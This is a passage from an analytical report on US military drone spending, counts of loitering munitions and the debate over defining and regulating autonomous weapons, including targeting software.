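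The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request is far larger than anything he counted. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), officials asked for $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". They also requested $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. The total is almost $75 billion, compared with $16.5 billion requested for autonomous systems and counter-drone capabilities in 2026.

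Most of the increase is for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to find and test drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since the group's request is $1 billion more than the whole category for autonomy, drones and logistics.

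Congress has not approved this money and looks unlikely to approve most of it. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the annual spending bills. It had done the same a year earlier. Defense One's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025) reported that the Pentagon requested $789 million for 2026 for prototypes of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, with only $111 million of that in the regular budget.

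Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* that by June 2026 the senators who write the defence spending bill were doubtful about another reconciliation bill. In *Coons*, Beinart (2026) quoted Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, as saying in November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Coons expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion. Congress had still not settled its regular spending bills for 2027.

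The Senate's draft bill would move some of the drone money into the regular budget. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argues that progress on drones and counter-drone systems needs steady yearly increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for these systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones. The $3 billion is about 5 percent of the DAWG's request but 13 times its entire 2026 budget. The $6.2 billion may not cover every drone in the bill, because the services also buy drones through their own programmes.

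The $75 billion figure is not directly comparable to Gettinger's $9.39 billion, so the two don't show that drone spending has grown eightfold. The new figure comes from broad categories that officials announced at a briefing, and it includes contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) and an unspecified amount for munitions. Gettinger started from individual line items and left out anything that was not mainly about unmanned systems. Both figures include counter-drone weapons.

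His method would also work less well on a budget like this one. The Pentagon has requested the DAWG's money as research funding, which Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop allows it to buy equipment as well as develop it. Gettinger's count of 3,447 vehicles left out drones bought with research money, which were mostly test aircraft at the time. Applying the same rule to the 2027 request would miss any drones the DAWG buys with its research funding. Reading the budget line by line also reveals less when a single office has requested more than $50 billion and the services will do much of the work.

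## What has he found and said about weapons that can attack without an operator?

By 2023 Gettinger had traced one-way attack drones back to the early 1970s and counted more than 210 types. He did not record which of them can choose a target by themselves.

The idea of an attack drone with no operator is older than the Predator. In *One way attack*, Gettinger (2023) describes AXILLARY, a project that DARPA began in early 1973. The Air Force's jet-powered drones had flown useful reconnaissance missions in Vietnam but were expensive to operate, and the Army and Marine Corps had struggled through the 1960s to build small remote-controlled ones. Hobbyists' model aircraft suggested a cheaper way. DARPA wanted fleets of small, explosive-carrying drones that would circle over an area until an enemy radar began searching for aircraft, then dive into the radar.

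DARPA left out the remote pilot to keep the aircraft cheap and simple. Brigadier General Lovic Hodnette, the Air Force's director of reconnaissance and electronic warfare, told Congress in March 1975, "We don't want a man in the loop." He wanted a drone that would find a radar, hit it and not return, because recovering the aircraft took people and logistics.

Neither AXILLARY nor the programmes that followed it produced a working weapon. Gettinger blames budget cuts and a shift towards more complicated designs. He thinks the programmes probably contributed to the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) that became the first commercially successful loitering munition. In the article he doesn't explain how the American work reached Israel, so the link is plausible but unproven. His publications also differ on when IAI unveiled the Harpy. *Database of One-Way Attack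 Drones* (Gettinger, 2023) gives 1986, while the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017) gives the early 1990s.

### How these weapons get their targets

The Harpy does much of what DARPA had wanted. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, describe its attack, mostly from IAI's own material:

1. Before launch, the crew sets an area to search and the radar frequencies to look for.
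2. The drone flies to the area by itself and circles, listening for those frequencies.
3. If it detects a match, it homes in on the signal and explodes.
4. If the radar switches off first, the drone abandons the attack and goes back to circling.

People decide where the Harpy searches and what kind of target it attacks, but the drone selects the individual radar. It can fly for up to nine hours, so it can attack hours after launch, and nobody has to approve the attack. Radars suit this method because the drone can detect their transmissions, so it doesn't need to recognise anything in a picture.

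The Switchblade 300 is a small American munition mostly for use against people and unprotected weapons. A human operator selects the target by marking it on live video, then arms the warhead. The Switchblade follows the target, even if it moves, and steers itself through the final dive. The operator can still call off the attack, for instance if a civilian appears.

Gettinger also includes drones that follow pre-programmed directions to a stationary target. These can hit the target without an operator in control, but a person, not the drone, chose it before launch.

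Official definitions depend on that choice. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the current version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test is much the same. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on an international definition, although Sari (2026) finds that most definitions rest on the same ability to select and attack targets without human intervention. By this test the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, but a Switchblade used as described above and a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates are not.

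### From 35 types to more than 210

The Center's 2017 study identified about 35 types of one-way attack drone in use or development in eight countries. In 2023, Gettinger, by then at the Vertical Flight Society, found more than 210 types from 32 countries. According to C-UAS Hub, a website on counter-drone technology, his full report found that as many new models had appeared in the previous two years as in the five decades before.

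The producers also changed. Gettinger writes that the United States and Israel accounted for nearly two-thirds of the types before 2018, though the entries in his database add up to 34 of 58, or 59 percent. Their share fell to 12 percent of the models unveiled from 2018 to 2022, while Asian producers had more than a third. China and India lead the Asian producers in the database, and Indian companies had revealed at least 14 types, largely in response to requests from India's armed forces.

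American and Israeli companies unveiled 14 types from 2013 to 2017 and 16 in the next five years, according to the dates in the database. Their share fell because companies elsewhere unveiled well over 100.

Demand also grew in the United States, where Gettinger found about $622 million for one-way attack drones in the Pentagon's 2024 budget request, 85 percent more than the year before. The money was for around half a dozen projects, ranging from weapons carried by soldiers to ones for vehicles and aircraft.

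The 2017 count of 35 types covered only those in use or development, whereas about 13 percent of the more than 210 types counted in 2023 are historical aircraft, some from the 1970s. Excluding them leaves roughly 185, so the count grew more than fivefold in six years rather than sixfold.

The definition of a loitering munition also seems to have widened. In 2017 the Center described it as a drone that attacks ground targets, with cameras that let a human "targeter" guide it. The 2023 database covers all one-way attack drones, including some that appear to be for use against other drones, such as Ukraine's Fowler CUAS (counter-unmanned aircraft system). It also lists Iranian models that existed before 2017 and may not have met the earlier description.

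The database gives a year of unveiling for nearly every type, which allows a comparison under a single definition.

| | Types | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Center's 2017 study | about 35 | 8 |
| 2023 database, types unveiled by the end of 2016 | 50 | 12 |
| 2023 database, all types | more than 210 | 32 |

On this basis, the number of types grew a little more than fourfold. Even that may be slightly too high, because old designs that failed without publicity are harder to find than new ones with web pages. Still, about three-quarters of the types in the database first appeared in 2017 or later, so Gettinger was right that the market had changed dramatically.

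Each type is a design, though, so the count doesn't show how many of each were built. A company that offers one munition in several sizes adds several types. The Israeli firm UVision has nine in the database, all named Hero followed by a number. A few other entries are unnamed products with almost no specifications.

### What the database leaves out

Gettinger's database lists each drone's country, maker, year, shape, size, weight, payload, range, endurance, ceiling and speed. It has no column for guidance or autonomy, so nobody can use it to count autonomous weapons.

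The database lists the same endurance, ceiling and top speed for two IAI drones, the Harpy and the later Harop. But the Harpy hunts for radar signals on its own, while IAI says the Harop's operator picks a target from its video and directs the attack. Gettinger's categories don't separate the two by autonomy either. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* reports that his full study divides one-way attack drones into anti-radar, portable and Iranian systems.

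Watts and Bode cover far fewer weapons, but unlike Gettinger, they record what each of their 24 loitering munitions can do by itself in flight and in attack, and what control a person has over its targeting. They drew on brochures, government statements, press reports and social media, and they call the results indicative. They had not used the weapons or seen them tested, and could not tell whether armed forces had fielded every feature that a manufacturer advertised. For the Harop, they cite both IAI, which describes an operator in control, and analysts who describe a drone that can find and attack targets with no human intervention. If Gettinger had added a column for autonomy, he would have had to settle disputes like this for more than 200 types.

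In the accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) find that manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must authorise each strike, and they found references to artificial intelligence in only two of the 24, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. They say it is unclear whether armed forces have used even the Harpy's autonomous mode.

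The Kargu-2 is the best-known disputed case. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it a year earlier. Bode and Watts say the panel appeared to describe attacks without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions. But before the UN report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertising is evidence of what the weapon could do, or at least of what STM wanted buyers to think it could do, but it doesn't establish what happened in Libya.

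Bode and Watts argue that such weapons are already eroding human control. An operator under pressure may trust the machine's suggestion too readily, or may not know enough about the scene to question it. It is also harder to foresee what a munition will hit when it searches a wide area for hours. Fourteen of the 24 weapons can target people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. An army that is losing may be tempted to switch on an autonomous mode it doesn't normally use.

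They want a binding treaty that would require a person to assess each attack directly and in real time. It would also limit how long and over what area these weapons can search, keep machine learning out of targeting, and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would bar loitering munitions that work as autonomous weapons from populated areas.

Bode and Watts have stronger evidence about what the weapons could do than about how armies use them. They wrote in 2023 that loitering munitions did not appear to be in use as autonomous weapons. For someone who thinks rules should follow demonstrated harm, this makes a treaty premature. Bode and Watts see it as a reason to act before autonomous use becomes normal. The Kargu-2 dispute supports their argument, since outsiders may be unable to tell when an army has let a weapon attack without an operator.

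Gettinger commented on a draft of their report, which cites an earlier article of his for the number of countries that make loitering munitions. They argue for a treaty, but neither his commenting on the draft nor the citation shows that he agrees.

### What Gettinger has said about autonomy

Gettinger's fullest discussion of autonomy is in *The Drone Primer*, from 2014. He and his colleagues wrote that an autonomous machine must be able to sense its surroundings, draw conclusions, weigh possible actions, act on its decision and adapt. They concluded that no machine, military or civilian, could then make fully autonomous decisions.

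The *Primer*'s test for full autonomy is much harder to meet than the Pentagon's test for an autonomous weapon. A Harpy that matches a signal to a stored frequency and dives has selected and attacked a target, but that process involves little weighing of options. It can therefore be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and still fall well short of full autonomy in the *Primer*.

The *Primer* gives two reasons why armed forces want autonomy. An enemy can attack the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a machine may be able to process information and decide faster than a person. Gettinger's later account gives cost as the reason in the 1970s. Resistance to attacks on the radio link has since become a selling point. Wahid Nawabi, who runs AeroVironment, the Switchblade's manufacturer, has suggested that a future Switchblade could find a target itself and need only a brief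 signal from the operator to confirm it, which would make jamming less of a problem.

The *Primer* presents two opposing views on the ethics of autonomous weapons without choosing between them. The roboticist Ron Arkin argues that autonomous machines could behave more ethically than soldiers because they can adhere to the rules of war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants an international ban because it believes machines can't deal with complex ethical situations. The authors say in the introduction that they left out their own opinions.

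Gettinger's later work is just as restrained. The Center's 2017 page says that loitering gives the targeter time to decide "when and what to strike", which makes loitering sound like an aid to human judgement, though the Center also promised to examine the "potential benefits and dangers" of the weapons' spread. Bode and Watts see the same hours in the air as a danger, because nobody knows the exact target at launch. Both views can be right, depending on whether a person or a sensor decides what to strike during that time.

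In his 2020 interview with Inside Unmanned Systems, Gettinger called the trend toward lighter munitions that more drones could carry "not really a revolution, but it's certainly an evolution". He was not commenting on autonomy. In his 2023 article, he predicts that armed forces will keep relying on drones for precise, lethal attacks. He takes no position on a ban or a treaty in the *Primer*, the interview or the article.

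### Software as the weapon

In 2026 the American debate turned to the software that chooses targets for drones. In their paper *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington argue that this software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's definition already depends on what people do rather than on what a weapon is made of. But Bondar and Mande write that officials still apply it to the object that explodes, even though software can combine data from many sensors, assign targets and determine when to strike.

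Bondar and Mande's main example is Ukraine, which has around 400 types of drone and manages them through a system called Delta. A single strike by a first-person-view drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. They think software is the only way to reduce that number.

The paper is less clear about how much autonomy already exists. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but it later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". It also predicts that targeting software will "soon" work without a human operator, so its proposed definition partly prepares for weapons that don't exist yet. Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with these weapons now, with better testing, so that it can keep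 up with Russia.

If they are right about where the decision is made, counting aircraft is an even weaker way to track autonomous weapons, because the same drone could need an operator's approval under one program and attack without it under another. Gettinger's database would have one entry for both.

The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 2023, does not ban them. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive seems to have been announced by early December.

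Experts disagree about how far the update should go. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argues for a more limited revision. The House Armed Services Committee has moved in the direction Bondar and Mande recommend, though its concern is how AI might draw up target lists. Its version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

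Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command for these weapons in early October. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Pentagon officials now had deadlines for working out the details.
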